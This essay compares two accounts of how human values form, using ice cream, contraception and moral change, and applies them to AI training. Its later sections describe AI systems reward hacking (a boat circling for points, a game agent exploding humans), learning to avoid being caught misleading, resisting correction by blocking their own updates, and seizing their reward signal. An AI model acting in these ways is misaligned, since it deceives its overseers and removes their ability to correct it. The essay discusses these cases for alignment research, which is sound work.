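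Pope later added a section to the post to explain why it doesn't matter that humans evolved in a world without ice cream. A modern baby doesn't inherit its ancestors' memories, skills or favourite foods, and has to learn its own from what is around it. Ancestral and modern life were therefore separate rounds of training, one with gazelles and one with ice cream. In each, people came to like what had rewarded them, which is as unsurprising as children in two countries growing up to like different breakfasts. The change can look like an alarming failure if we treat ancestral life as training and modern life as the period after it, as though the same people had learned to pursue gazelles and then pursued ice cream instead.

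The ancestors' meals therefore influenced the reward circuits the woman was born with, but they are not part of her training data and affected what she learned to value only indirectly. Pope allows that genes set up a few behaviours directly, such as pulling a hand back from a hot stove, but thinks people learn the great majority of what they know and value during their lives.

Pope also argues that the woman would not have acquired a preference for ice cream if eating it had given her no reward. This is too strong if wanting a food counts as a preference. The experiment with tea jelly suggests that people can put a value on a food they have never eaten. The woman in the ice cream example already valued it at 1.1 before her first bowl, because she had learned from other foods to value sweetness and fat. If someone had blocked only the reward from ice cream, she would still have wanted it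 until she tried it and was disappointed. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's early essay, which describes taste buds as making an animal want foods similar to the one it has just eaten.

So Pope's account does need some generalisation, but the woman generalised from other foods she had eaten herself, and she liked ice cream as she expected.

### Choosing a rule or choosing each reward

Pope's practical lesson from the example was not to reward AI systems for bad behaviour. Several readers thought this missed Yudkowsky's point. One asked what in the human brain could have identified ice cream as a bad thing to reward and withheld the reward. Nothing could, because the brain's reward circuits respond to sugar and fat whatever the source. To that reader, Pope seemed to be telling designers to use the correct reward function, when the difficulty is knowing which one is correct.

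Another reader argued that designers are in the same position as evolution. They choose the mechanism that gives out rewards, but not each reward. Once a system leaves its carefully chosen training data and keeps learning in the world, its designers no longer control what the mechanism rewards. A third reader replied that a system doesn't have to learn in the world, because its designers could collect its experiences and use them to retrain it under supervision.

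Pope answered that the lesson wasn't meant as a complete proposal for making AI safe, and that evolution had far less control than designers have. Evolution could adjust the reward circuits slightly from one generation to the next, but it couldn't control what anyone ate or correct a reward that had gone to the wrong thing. Designers can choose a model's training examples and correct misdirected rewards. This difference is real but one of degree, because someone who can inspect every example still has to recognise a bad one. Pope also acknowledges that people who use a learned reward function may not know exactly what it rewards.

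One critic accepted that an agent that does what it was rewarded for hasn't failed to learn, but blamed the choice of reward instead. The critic also questioned whether a human lifetime corresponds to an AI system's training. Perhaps evolution corresponds to the long training of a language model, and a lifetime corresponds to the model reading a single prompt. Modern life would then come after training, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. For ice cream, though, Pope's comparison seems better, because a taste for it can last for decades, more like something training has stored in a model than a passing response to a prompt.

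### Where the values are

Another reply was that Pope had focused on the wrong part of the mind. On this view, one part of a person's mind evaluates what happens to her and holds her core values, while another works out how to get good evaluations. Reward changes the second part, but what that part learns is only a means of getting good evaluations. The ice cream example is about how the evaluating part came to differ from what evolution selected for, so it doesn't matter that the rest of the brain learns as it should.

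This reader also gave an example of a real failure to generalise at the level Pope was discussing. Someone who enjoys ice cream might conclude that she likes licking cold things and, on a winter's day, put her tongue on a metal pole. The feature formula can produce this mistake, just as it led the woman to expect too much of crushed ice. Unlike the woman who came to like ice cream, the person who licks the pole has learned the wrong lesson from her own experience.

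But a person's values may not lie in the part that evaluates. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky enjoys the taste of chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and would happily redesign either the chocolate or the human body. People who would accept changes to their own reward circuits for the sake of their health seem to care about something beyond what those circuits reward. Someone who places all values in the evaluating part could answer that illness is unpleasant too, so one part of the reward function is outweighing another. Wentworth and Lorell would reject that answer because they treat reward as evidence about values.

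### Three levels

The two sides agree about most of the facts, including that evolution produced the reward circuits, that the circuits respond to ice cream, and that people learn from this response. They disagree about what the example shows largely because they describe different levels of the same process. Pope distinguishes three levels in any learner, and the last column of this table applies them to the woman and her ice cream.

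| What the level does | In a person | In an AI system | With ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code | Leads to a brain that gives a large reward for a food that didn't exist when the reward function evolved |
| Stores what the learner picks up | Connections between brain cells | The network's weights | The woman's value for ice cream rises after that reward |
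| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | The network's activity as it handles an input | She walks across town to buy some |

Yudkowsky's claim holds at the level of natural selection. Selection favoured a reward function that led people to nourishing food when they could choose only from the foods of the time. The same function now gives large rewards for food that often harms them. This is also part of Pope's own explanation.

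Pope's claim holds at the middle level. The woman's value function changed in line with the rewards she got, so her liking for ice cream isn't an example of a learner that behaves one way in training and another way afterwards. It therefore isn't direct evidence that a trained AI system will do this. Such evidence would have to come from a single learner that encounters something new after its training, like a person who has eaten ice cream and then comes across a frozen pole.

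The distinction between levels doesn't establish Pope's stronger claim that we can learn roughly nothing from evolution about how hard it is to give AI systems the right values. AI systems also have a top level, which people design. The ice cream example shows that a reward function can work well in the conditions that shaped it and then reward something quite different when conditions change. Designers could create such a reward function even if every system they built learned perfectly from its rewards.

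Even with the levels separated, whether people extend old values or acquire new ones depends on whether a person's values lie in her reward function or her value function. Both sides are also too confident that her reward function stayed the same, since eight weeks of rich snacks seem to have changed how people's brains responded to food.

### Could anyone have predicted it?

Whether an observer could have predicted humans' liking for ice cream depends on what the observer knows. In an invented example, one reward function might add a food's percentages of sugar and fat, while another counts only the larger percentage. Fruit with 5 per cent sugar and no fat scores 5 under both rules, and meat with 10 per cent fat and no sugar scores 10 under both. If human ancestors rarely ate sugar and fat together, both rules would have led them to the same food, so natural selection would hardly have favoured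 one over the other. But ice cream, which contains both sugar and fat, scores 30 under the first rule and 20 under the second.

An observer who knew only which foods had helped people's ancestors couldn't tell which rule people ended up with, but one who could give a person sugar and cream and measure the reward could find out in a few minutes. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger when applied to an observer who knows only how a mind was shaped than to one who can also examine the mind.

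Both invented rules fail on the mixture of honey and fat, which scores 91 under the first and 50 under the second, far above ice cream. To predict that people would buy ice cream instead, an observer would also need to know about things such as temperature, texture and how much fat a person can eat before feeling sick.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson (2025) doubts that we can learn nothing about what a mind will want later from its past selection or training. In a comment on the review, Falk Lieder argues that people's liking for ice cream was predictable. An animal with limited brainpower needs detectors for useful achievements, such as finding calories. These detectors can check only a few features, and only roughly, so we should expect new things that share those features to set them off. Lieder thinks we should be able to predict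 many similar failures in AI systems.

Erich Grunewald replied that this works for simple cases like ice cream but not for poetry, chess, comedy or life in a monastery. A theory of crude detectors might predict that people will come to want some things that don't help them reproduce, but not that chess will be one of them. The same limit applies to food, since Lieder's approach explains why people would like some sweet, fatty food that their ancestors never had, but not why they would like ice cream in particular.

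### Bear fat with honey and salt

The argument assumes that the aliens were wrong about bear fat. In November 2025 someone at a residency for bloggers decided to check. They bought a jar of bear fat from a company in Vermont, choosing rendered fat because raw fat might contain parasites, and served it with local honey, flakes of salt, bread and crackers. About ten people came to try it, and six filled in a survey asking them to rate the snack and ice cream out of 10.

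Of the six tasters, three preferred ice cream, two preferred the bear fat, and one gave both a 10. Both averaged 8.5. Nobody rated the bear fat below 7, while one person gave ice cream a 6. The author, who isn't one of the six, gave the bear fat a 6 or 7 and thought it would work better as an appetiser than a dessert.

The author listed several reasons to be cautious about this result. The respondents had chosen to try bear fat and stayed to fill in a survey, so they were far from typical. They may have enjoyed the novelty, and might not choose the snack over ice cream if they could have it every day. They had just tasted the bear fat but were rating ice cream from memory. The bear fat also came with expensive honey and salt, while the ice cream they had in mind may have been an ordinary brand.

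Others added that some of the tasters might have wanted to prove Yudkowsky wrong, and that eating a little fat on a cracker is very different from eating a bowl of it. People can comfortably finish a bowl of ice cream, but several commenters expected half a cup of bear fat to make most people feel ill. One suggested that cream is easier to digest in large amounts because its fat is already dispersed in water.

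Even so, the test is some evidence against one version of the argument. If the aliens had predicted only that people would enjoy bear fat with honey and salt, they would have been right about these six people but still wrong about what shops sell. The author points out that what shops sell also depends on practical matters, such as cattle being much easier to domesticate than bears. To predict that, an alien would need to know about farming, refrigeration and prices as well as taste.

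The cost of farming bears can't be the whole explanation, because pork and beef fat are cheap and few people eat them with honey and salt for dessert. But some popular foods come close to what the aliens predicted. One commenter mentioned maple-glazed bacon, which is fatty, sweet and salty, and is sold in shops. The aliens' mistake looks smaller if they only had to predict the general kind of food than if they had to predict which food would be most popular.

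Another commenter noticed that the test could reverse the book's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mind's strange wants to show once it has the power to get whatever it likes. If people really preferred bear fat and ate ice cream only because bears are hard to farm, then greater power would bring people closer to what the aliens predicted. But the commenter thought that people who could engineer any food, or alter their own taste buds, would probably move on to something much stranger than bear fat or ice cream.

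One reader proposed a better test, which was to give away ice cream at one public stall and the bear fat snack at another and see which had the longer queue. Another objected that the queues would partly measure how good each food looked and how people felt about being seen eating it. The queues would show what people wanted before tasting the bear fat, whereas the survey showed how much they liked it afterwards. The second reader suggested a blind tasting instead, but still expected ice cream to win.

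## Whether changed moral and family values extend the old ones

People don't have to justify liking ice cream, but they do argue about how many children to have and how well to treat strangers, and sometimes an argument changes what they want. Neither model was designed to explain such changes, since they can happen without the person tasting or receiving anything.

### Contraception

Yudkowsky uses contraception as an example in much the same way as he uses ice cream. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves in later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists call this success inclusive genetic fitness. Yet many people use contraception to have fewer children than they could. In Yudkowsky's account, people's desires kept leading them to have children while technology changed slowly, but stopped doing so reliably when contraception and much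 else arrived in a single burst.

Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects that selection favoured particular traits, not fitness itself, and that fitness measures how strongly it favoured them. Sotala imagines someone breeding 100 moths for a pale colour. In one generation, each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. Those figures are the variants' fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness, not fitness. Among wild moths in English cities, dark ones spread when soot made them harder for birds to see, and pale ones returned when the air cleared.

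Sotala thinks people mostly still want the particular things that selection made them want. They want to have sex, have children, and look after children, each for its own sake. Wanting sex was never enough to pass on genes, because children need years of care to survive.

Limiting family size isn't new either. Sotala quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood* on foraging peoples who killed or abandoned some of their newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, researchers recorded this for 54 of 141 births. Foragers must carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, so they have fewer children than farmers do, whose children can soon work. Sotala concludes that people have always weighed children against other things, and that the same evolved way of weighing them leads to small families in one setting and large ones in another. Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning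 modern people to foragers' habits. If he's right, we should expect small families.

The impact formula that de Font-Reaulx applied to a flu vaccine shows how behaviour could change this much while desires stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a couple with three children value sex at 2 and a fourth child at −30, because they couldn't afford one. If the chance of conceiving is 5 per cent, sex is worth 2 − 0.05 × 30 = 0.5 to them. If contraception cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, sex is worth 1.97. They will have more sex and fewer children, although they value sex and a fourth child as they did before. For a couple who value sex at 2 and a first child at +30, sex is worth 3.5 without contraception and 2.03 with it, so they won't use it.

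Sotala's evidence that foragers and farmers weigh the value of children in the same way is weaker. It comes from one book, and the two groups differ in their customs as well as in how useful their children are. It would help to know whether foragers who took up farming soon wanted more children, before they had time to adopt their neighbours' ideas about families.

### The same drives with different results

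Leo Gao, who made the main objection in the comments, agreed that people still have the drives they were selected for but said nobody had denied this. We have these drives because they led our ancestors to have surviving children, and the same drives now lead to fewer and fewer children. Gao would bet that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves.

Another commenter thought infanticide was a poor comparison, because it spares a woman none of the danger or physical strain of pregnancy. The commenter added that a man could have hundreds of children by donating to sperm banks, while giving up almost nothing, but hardly any men try. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection couldn't have favoured donating. This explains why men don't want to donate, but it also supports the commenter's point that people can know what would spread their genes and not care.

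Sotala then separated two versions of the evolutionary argument, accepting the weak one and rejecting the strong one. The weak version says that a drive keeps working in new conditions whatever it evolved to achieve, so we can't assume its results will stay the same. The strong version says that human history gives us good reason to expect the results to become unrecognisable. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, an essay from the other side of the debate, likewise treats it as uncontroversial that people regularly trade fitness for other things, and argues separately for a stronger conclusion about AI.

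Gao thinks the weak version is enough for the argument, because some drives specify almost nothing about how to satisfy them. The drive to breathe comes with the behaviour that satisfies it, but people have to work out what to do about curiosity and the fear of death. For nearly all of history, nobody could wipe out a disease. When people eradicated smallpox, they needed international organisations and the mass production of microscopic things, but they didn't need a new drive.

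Sotala answers that people in the distant past would have understood this perfectly well and might have cheered the doctors. Similarly, we can understand what Homer's characters want. A warrior from a tribe that raids its neighbours would despise office life, but Sotala thinks he might come round to it if he found he could earn love, respect and power there too.

But we can understand a warrior's values without sharing them, as when a reader sees why a Greek hero wants captives and is still appalled. Sotala can say that the hero and the reader both want respect and have learned different ways to get it, but Millgram's complaint about the blender applies here. If a desire is general enough to cover both raiding a village and getting promoted at an insurance firm, we can't use it to predict which of the two someone will want to do.

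### Which values were the true ones?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies how AI systems might extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, is more doubtful that people keep their values through such changes. Before contraception, people had something like a bundle of values that included having children and enjoying sex. Contraception let them enjoy sex without having children. Most of us now think this was a reasonable way to extend the old values, but some people still strongly disagree. Armstrong expects that a survey taken before contraception would have found very mixed opinions, especially if childbirth had already become safe.

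To show that people kept their true values, we would have to decide which of those answers expressed those values. Armstrong suspects that we decide this afterwards, by calling whatever survived our "true values". But Armstrong thinks people do more than rationalise, and that they preserve some of what they valued and adjust the rest, with some skill and many failures.

Byrnes mentions a similar suspicion about growing up. A cynic could say that when we credit our changes of mind to getting older and wiser, we are just counting whatever views we ended up with as the wiser ones.

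Armstrong had compared people who use contraception to an AI system that seizes control of its own reward signal. Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, replied that he doubted anything like this had happened. He thinks people probably want sex and want children because different kinds of past reward reinforced each desire, so they may never have had a single value for contraception to split. Turner also thinks that people cope well with such changes because of how they learn during their lives, and that researchers should study that learning process instead of copying the reasoning people do at the time.

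Armstrong thought the reasoning might matter more. People seem to have an instinctive grasp of only very small numbers, but they invented a method of addition that works for numbers of any size. A method for extending values might likewise work far beyond the experiences that led people to it. Turner doubted that even the grasp of small numbers is instinctive, and suspected that brains just learn it easily.

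Turner and Armstrong weren't sure how much they disagreed, and their claims are compatible. Turner explains where the desires come from, while Armstrong asks what justifies calling the resulting values faithful to those desires. Even a complete record of someone's past rewards wouldn't answer Armstrong's question, because it could show that she had separate desires for sex and for children, but not which she ought to give up when she can no longer have both.

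### Simpler principles

People can also reorganise their values on purpose. In *Value systematization*, Ngo (2023) describes how someone can come to see her existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do this with beliefs, as when physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. But a scientist weighs simplicity against fit with the data, whereas someone revising her values weighs it against keeping her existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism.

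Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, but come to care mainly about increasing welfare. This goal accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where they conflict, but utilitarians must also accept some conclusions most people find repugnant. Ngo thinks this is why utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

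In moral foundations theory, psychologists trace people's moral judgements to five basic concerns, such as preventing harm and respecting authority. According to Ngo, many Westerners now treat preventing harm as the basic concern and the other four as ways to do it. This makes them less likely than other people to condemn something disgusting but harmless, such as eating the body of someone who had consented.

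Some invented numbers show how the trade-off could work. Suppose a woman has 20 firm moral judgements. Five principles together fit all 20, and a single principle about harm fits 16. She scores each set of principles by

score = judgements kept − c × number of principles

where c is how much she dislikes complexity. The five principles score 20 − 5c and the single principle scores 16 − c, so the two are equal when c is 1. If c is 0.5, she keeps all five, by 17.5 to 15.5. If c is 2, she adopts the single principle, by 14 to 10, and gives up four of her old judgements.

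Neither the generalising model nor the updating model describes this well. The woman hasn't received a reward or learned a fact about any of the 20 cases. Her new principle extends her old values in that it comes entirely from them and lets her judge cases she has never considered. But it also overrules those values in four of the 20 cases. Whether her values seem to have grown or been lost depends on whether she is asked about those four or the other 16.

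Ngo points out that people rarely feel any need to make their tastes in food consistent. A woman who loves ice cream and hates custard won't be bothered by the inconsistency, but she might be if she condemned people who kick dogs and then thought about how farmers treat pigs. Experiments on taste therefore leave out a large part of how moral values change.

Values can also become narrower. Ngo suggests that someone may start out caring about doing good in general and end up caring mainly about one or two causes, or start out valuing friendship and end up valuing a few particular friends. Simplicity can explain this narrowing too, if the person hardly ever uses the broader value.

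### Caring about people one never meets

The two models differ most on the widening of moral concern. Byrnes would refuse to destroy a planet of peaceful aliens for a bubble tea, and explains this by a learned model of other people that updates only when people are present. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the full story, in which Byrnes gets a series of offers that start small and get worse each day. On the first day, pressing a button puts a speck of dust in one alien's eye and protects 100,000 humans from HIV, and Byrnes presses it.

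Each choice stays secret, but the thought of the aliens suffering is still as immediately unpleasant to Byrnes as stubbing a toe. The pause in learning keeps this reaction from fading when harmful choices go unpunished.

Beren Millidge, who has worked on neuroscience and machine learning, replied in 2025 that much of the morality that matters doesn't come from social instincts. In Millidge's view, people reasoned their way to wider compassion by trying to make their vague instincts general and consistent. Their conclusions spread through culture, and people who heard them often enough came to feel them. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had a modern utilitarian's intuitions, though some people now feel them strongly.

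Millidge also thought there was no need to imagine aliens, because for most of history people ignored suffering right in front of them. According to Millidge, almost nobody objected to slavery until the eighteenth century, even where they saw enslaved people every day. This is too sweeping, since enslaved people surely objected. But the indifference of so many others is a problem for an explanation that begins with faces and voices. Slave owners saw and heard the people they owned, so any innate detectors should have been working, yet many owners felt little compassion.

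Byrnes replied that compassion for distant strangers needs explaining but indifference to them does not, because people are indifferent to most things, such as whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. Byrnes also thought that Millidge exaggerated how unnatural this wider compassion is. Every moral movement appeals to something people already find moving, whether compassion, justice or spite. Xenophobia draws on human nature too, so our instincts may not determine which movement we join.

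Byrnes and Millidge also disagree about how people absorb culture. Byrnes thinks innate drives make people want to absorb it, and that they especially copy the habits and tastes of those they admire. On this view, reward is involved even when someone seems to have been persuaded by an argument. One could compare people who gave up meat after reading alone about farms with people who gave it up among vegetarian friends. If both groups came to feel equally strongly about not eating meat, that would favour Millidge, though someone reading alone can also admire the author.

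In a note added to the post in July 2026, Byrnes stands by the pause in learning as a mechanism but no longer treats it as central to where human kindness comes from. The slavery example also suggests that it isn't central, because a pause in learning can protect compassion that someone already has but doesn't explain why she has it for some people she meets and not for others.

Both accounts need old values as well as learning. In Millidge's account, people had to start reasoning from an instinct worth generalizing, and in Byrnes's, detectors have to train a model before it can respond to aliens. The accounts differ mainly over whether people feel that something matters before or after they conclude that it does. If people usually accept that distant strangers matter and only later feel it, reasoning can change what a person finds rewarding, whereas in the simple updating model reward always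 comes before value.

### Working towards a value

Someone can also set out to acquire a new value. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) gives the example of a person who tries to learn to appreciate classical music. She knows she can't yet hear what is good about it, so her reason for listening can't be that she enjoys it. Callard argues that the listener is acting on a proleptic reason, which is a provisional reason based on a partial grasp of something she hopes to understand better, rather than satisfying a value she already has.

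Callard developed this into a book, *Aspiration* (2018), which also discusses parenthood. Paul had argued that nobody can know beforehand what it is like to have a child, which makes the decision look like walking off a cliff. According to Thomason's *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"* (2019), Callard answers that people approach parenthood gradually. They imagine it, read about it and spend time with other people's children, and the final decision is only one step in a longer change. Their reasons are based partly on who they are now and partly on who they are trying to become.

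The music student chooses her new value before it has rewarded her. This distinguishes her from the woman who tries ice cream because she likes sweet things and from the baby who comes to want juice because it rewarded him. A defender of the generalising model can say that the student already wanted to be cultured or to please a friend, or that she trusted people who told her she was missing something. Callard would reply that this explains why she goes to the concert, but not why she would feel she had failed if she impressed everyone there and still didn't appreciate the music.

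That reply works only if people can tell aspiration from changes that resemble it, and Thomason doubts that they always can. Someone who wants to like yoga may not know whether she is starting to feel relaxed or just telling herself so, and her friends can't tell either. Another person might start getting up early because it is the only time she can exercise, find that she has more energy, and eventually realize that she has become a morning person. She acquired a value and can explain what is good about it, but she never aspired to it. Thomason suspects that philosophers, who tend to plan their lives carefully, overestimate how often people change in the way Callard describes.

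*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a more hostile review, objects that Callard's aspirants don't want to do the things they pursue, and only respect them intellectually. Many people who learn to love music enjoy some of it from the start. The ordinary mixed model covers them well, because a student's existing tastes lead her to a first concert and the pleasure she finds there changes those tastes. Callard's account is most useful for the student who gets no pleasure for months but persists.

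### A test using familiar cases

Honey, which the woman knew well before she tried ice cream, suggests a way to tell whether someone has extended a moral value or replaced it. Before and after people's values seem to change, we can ask them about familiar cases that no new fact affects. If their answers stay the same, they have probably applied an old value to something new. The more answers they reverse, the more of their old values they have replaced.

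Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the example of Anna, who gives up meat after changing her mind about the moral standing of animals. Suppose she had read that pigs feel pain much as dogs do. If she minds cruelty to dogs just as much as before, she has extended an old concern to pigs. But if she used to think that a dog's pain didn't matter and now thinks it does, what she read about pigs can't fully explain the change.

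Researchers could ask couples, before and after contraceptives reached their town, how many children they would want at a given income and with a given amount of help. If births fell but the answers stayed the same, couples had only gained more control over how many children they had. If the answers fell too, couples had also come to want fewer children.

The test needs answers recorded at the time, because people may later remember their old views as closer to their new ones than they were. This is how Armstrong's worry would arise within a single life. Old records help less when the concept itself changes. Ammann's Clara once thought honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements. If she said both before and after this change that honesty matters a great deal, the records would not show the difference unless someone had asked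 her about true but misleading statements.

The test can also miss a value that someone adds without changing the old ones. Ammann describes Bob, who values courage and comes to value compassion as well. If he still judges every familiar case of courage as he did before, the test will wrongly classify him as having only extended his old values, unless some of the questions involve compassion. The same problem arises with the music student, who had no earlier opinion of string quartets to reverse.

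The test fails most seriously when old values allow more than one extension. Ammann imagines a child who hates all violence. She might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Either way, she could keep every judgement she made as a child, so both views would pass the test as extensions of the same value, even though they lead to opposing political positions.

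Ammann would count this as a real change in values, because the child could have gone another way. If her later view had been inevitable, it would only have revealed a value she already held. This rule covers what the familiar cases miss, but used alone it is too strict, because it would count almost every extension of a value as a change. Clara, for example, could have focused on white lies instead of misleading truths. A more useful test is how far the old values narrowed the possibilities. The child could become a pacifist or a police officer, but probably not an admirer of duelling.

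To measure this, researchers would have to follow many people who started with similar values but met different arguments and experiences, and see how far their values diverged. They could do this for a change such as giving up meat, but not for one that took a whole society centuries, because it happened only once and most of the people who held the old values are dead. Millidge mentions the ancient Egyptians, who would probably have thought badly of a society that neglects the god Ra. They might have agreed with us after enough reflection, but Millidge admits that we would say so whether or not it was true.

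## What each model implies for training AI systems

Developers can't train an AI system on every situation it will meet, so they need to know what will determine its wants in situations it wasn't trained on. If the updating model is right about AI systems, a system comes to want whatever its training rewards, and its wants keep changing as long as it receives rewards, so developers need a reward function without mistakes. If the generalising model is right, training gives the system some values, which it applies to everything it meets afterwards, so developers need to know which features of the training examples it has come to value.

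Either can go wrong in a simple game. Google DeepMind (2020) describes an agent whose designers wanted it to finish a boat race quickly, but also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go round in circles hitting the same blocks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions another agent, rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The boat-race reward was wrong, while the coin reward was right but could be earned by pursuing more than one goal.

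The feature formula can reproduce the mistake with the coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the coin gives a reward of 1 and that the agent's weights start at 0. The right-hand end is easy to see, so it has a feature value of 1, while the coin is small and has a feature value of 0.5. The update rule settles on weights of 0.8 and 0.4, which predict the reward exactly (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1). If someone then moves the coin, the agent values the empty right-hand end at 0.8 and the coin at 0.2. Further learning would correct this, because running to the empty end brings no reward, but an agent that had stopped learning would keep running to the right-hand end.

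### Byrnes's dilemma

That seems to favour letting an AI system learn from reward indefinitely. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes argues that this is also dangerous. Byrnes considers a future AI that learns as people do, with one algorithm for facts and another for desires. The longer the algorithm for desires runs, the more closely the system's desires match its reward function, including its errors. For example, if the reward depends partly on human approval, the system could get more approval by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes doubts that anyone can write a reward function without loopholes like this.

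Developers could instead stop the updates once the system has the right desires. They might find its concept of human flourishing, make that concept strongly desirable to it, and keep any other desire from becoming as strong. But the concept is a loose bundle of associations, and new situations will fit some of them and conflict with others. For example, a system meant to be helpful might be able to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith, which would help him in one sense but override him in another. The system would then need concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept or value to cases where features that used to occur together no longer do.

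Developers would have to block some updates and allow others, because stopping training at the right moment wouldn't be enough. In ordinary statistics, stopping early can help because a model tends to learn the simple, true pattern before it starts fitting noise, but Byrnes sees no reason why the desire developers intend should be the simple one. "Don't get caught being misleading" is about as simple as "don't be misleading", and a system would probably learn the version about getting caught first, because people get annoyed when they catch a system misleading them.

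A system that understood its own training might also block updates itself by avoiding experiences that would change its desires, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes. This would be useful if the system already wanted what its developers intended, but dangerous if they were trying to correct its desires. Which desires it protected could depend on the order in which it acquired them, as in the example of the twins and chilli.

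### Why people might cope better

People also meet new cases, and they can usually still apply their values. Byrnes thinks this is because they can consult their own reward function. Someone who wonders whether a strange future would count as human flourishing considers it from several angles and notices how each one feels. Since "flourishing" largely means "good", she is using all her moral reasoning to decide what the word covers, so the concept naturally seems to extend well. An AI that had learned the concept without human instincts would have nothing similar to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike everything new.

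This seems to conflict with Byrnes's earlier doubt that a brain can run its reward function on imagined events. Both claims can be true if social instincts are an exception, as Byrnes's reaction to the suffering aliens suggests. In that case, we would expect people to extend their moral concepts more reliably than their tastes in food.

Millidge replied that an AI might well do the same. Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's language models, can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases. Its moral intuitions presumably come from similar cases in its training text, from people's writing about morality, and from later training on Anthropic's principles. Millidge would rather have the world ruled by a being with Claude Opus's morality than by a randomly chosen person.

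Byrnes had partly anticipated this, arguing that a language model can judge a bizarre future sensibly because the internet's science fiction, and people's reactions to it, have already made such futures familiar to the model. Byrnes also admitted that the explanation of why people cope better might be partly wrong, and agreed that today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. But Byrnes expects future systems to rely more on reward and less on imitation. The two therefore disagree mainly about how long models' good judgement will last, and less about current models.

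### Armstrong's programme

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. Physicists once explained light by a substance called the ether. When they gave up the ether, they extended the results they had based on it into a new framework instead of throwing them all out.

Armstrong wants AI systems to be able to extend values from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Nobody can define "human suffering" precisely enough to cover computer copies of people, or minds that several people share. But the instruction to prevent human suffering still has meaning, because we know what the term means in ordinary cases and have some idea how to extend it. Armstrong now calls this skill value generalisation, and considers it necessary and almost sufficient for alignment.

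On this argument, most known alignment failures are failures to generalise. A measure that tracks a goal in ordinary conditions stops tracking it once a system tries to maximise the measure. A system that seizes control of its reward signal has treated the signal as the goal, when it was only information about the goal. More limited safety methods have the same problem. Designers can make a system indifferent to being switched off, so that it won't resist, but it might still melt down the off switch to make a commemorative coin. It would have to understand what the switch is for in order to protect it.

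The boat is a problem for this argument. Its reward favoured going in circles from the start, and the agent learned to do what was rewarded, much as Pope says of people and ice cream. Armstrong could answer that the designers had failed to extend their goal to a course with green blocks on it. That may be true, but then the failure was the designers', and they needed a better reward. A system can also know how a value applies to a new case and not act on it. If that counts as a failure to generalise, the claim means little more than that misaligned systems don't do what people intended. Armstrong accepts that solving alignment would mean solving value generalisation, so the claim is useful only if it leads to methods that work.

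### A game called Humans

In 2026 Armstrong tested one such method on a small computer game. Human figures flee onto the screen from the left, and the player saves them by getting them past obstacles and off the right-hand side before they die. The player can make the leading human drill through an obstacle, or make that human explode, which clears some blocks but kills everyone nearby. A yellow bar at the top grows with each rescue, and a large yellow frowning face shows disapproval after an explosion.

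The experiment went as follows:

1. A person played several rounds well. A program studied the ten frames before and after each rescue and learned to recognise when a reward was due. It was almost always right about rescues it hadn't seen before.
2. It had mostly learned to look for the growing yellow bar, which is a simpler pattern than a human leaving the screen. The two always went together in the demonstrations, so the error didn't show.
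3. A second program then learned to play for this reward. The frowning face covered the bar in yellow, which the first program took for an even better sign than a rescue. The player learned to blow up one human after another.
4. The system compared its own highest-scoring moments with those in the demonstrations, using about 400 images from each of four sets. A classifier told explosions from rescues on its first pass through the images, but took longer to tell early levels of the game from later ones. The difference was therefore too large to be a mere change of level.
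5. The system labelled its own high-scoring moments as unrewarded and learned the reward again. A new player trained on this corrected reward drilled constantly, which is almost the best strategy.

The player could have found a clever new way to save people, so the large difference at step 4 didn't prove that anything was wrong. The system could have asked a human at that point. Armstrong instead tried having it use both the original and the corrected reward. When it maximised the lower of the two, it saved nearly everyone. A weighted average was riskier, and giving the faulty reward twice the weight was disastrous.

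To see why, suppose the original reward gives 1 for an explosion and 0.33 for a rescue, while the corrected reward gives 0 and 1. If each outcome gets the lower of its two rewards, the rescue wins by 0.33 to 0. In an equally weighted average, the rescue wins by 0.67 to 0.5. If the original reward gets double weight, the explosion wins by 0.67 to 0.56.

A reader who reran the experiment found that the correction had changed the behaviour but not what the reward program responded to. Its response to a growing bar with no rescue was 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 afterwards, and it still barely responded to a rescue if the bar didn't move. Labelling explosions as bad could rule them out, but it couldn't teach the program to tell rescues from bar movement, because every rescue in the game moved the bar. The reader then added altered images, labelled as rewards, in which a human escaped and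 the bar stayed still. As few as 40 of these made the program respond to rescues, and its response to the bar alone fell from 0.52 to 0.19.

But someone had to know that the humans mattered and the bar didn't. The system's method only made it treat rewards unlike those in its examples as suspect. The woman who tried ice cream would have had the same reason to distrust it, because it was better than anything she had experienced. Such a rule can protect old values from an error, but it could also stop a learner from finding anything new worth wanting.

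### Deep values and surface preferences

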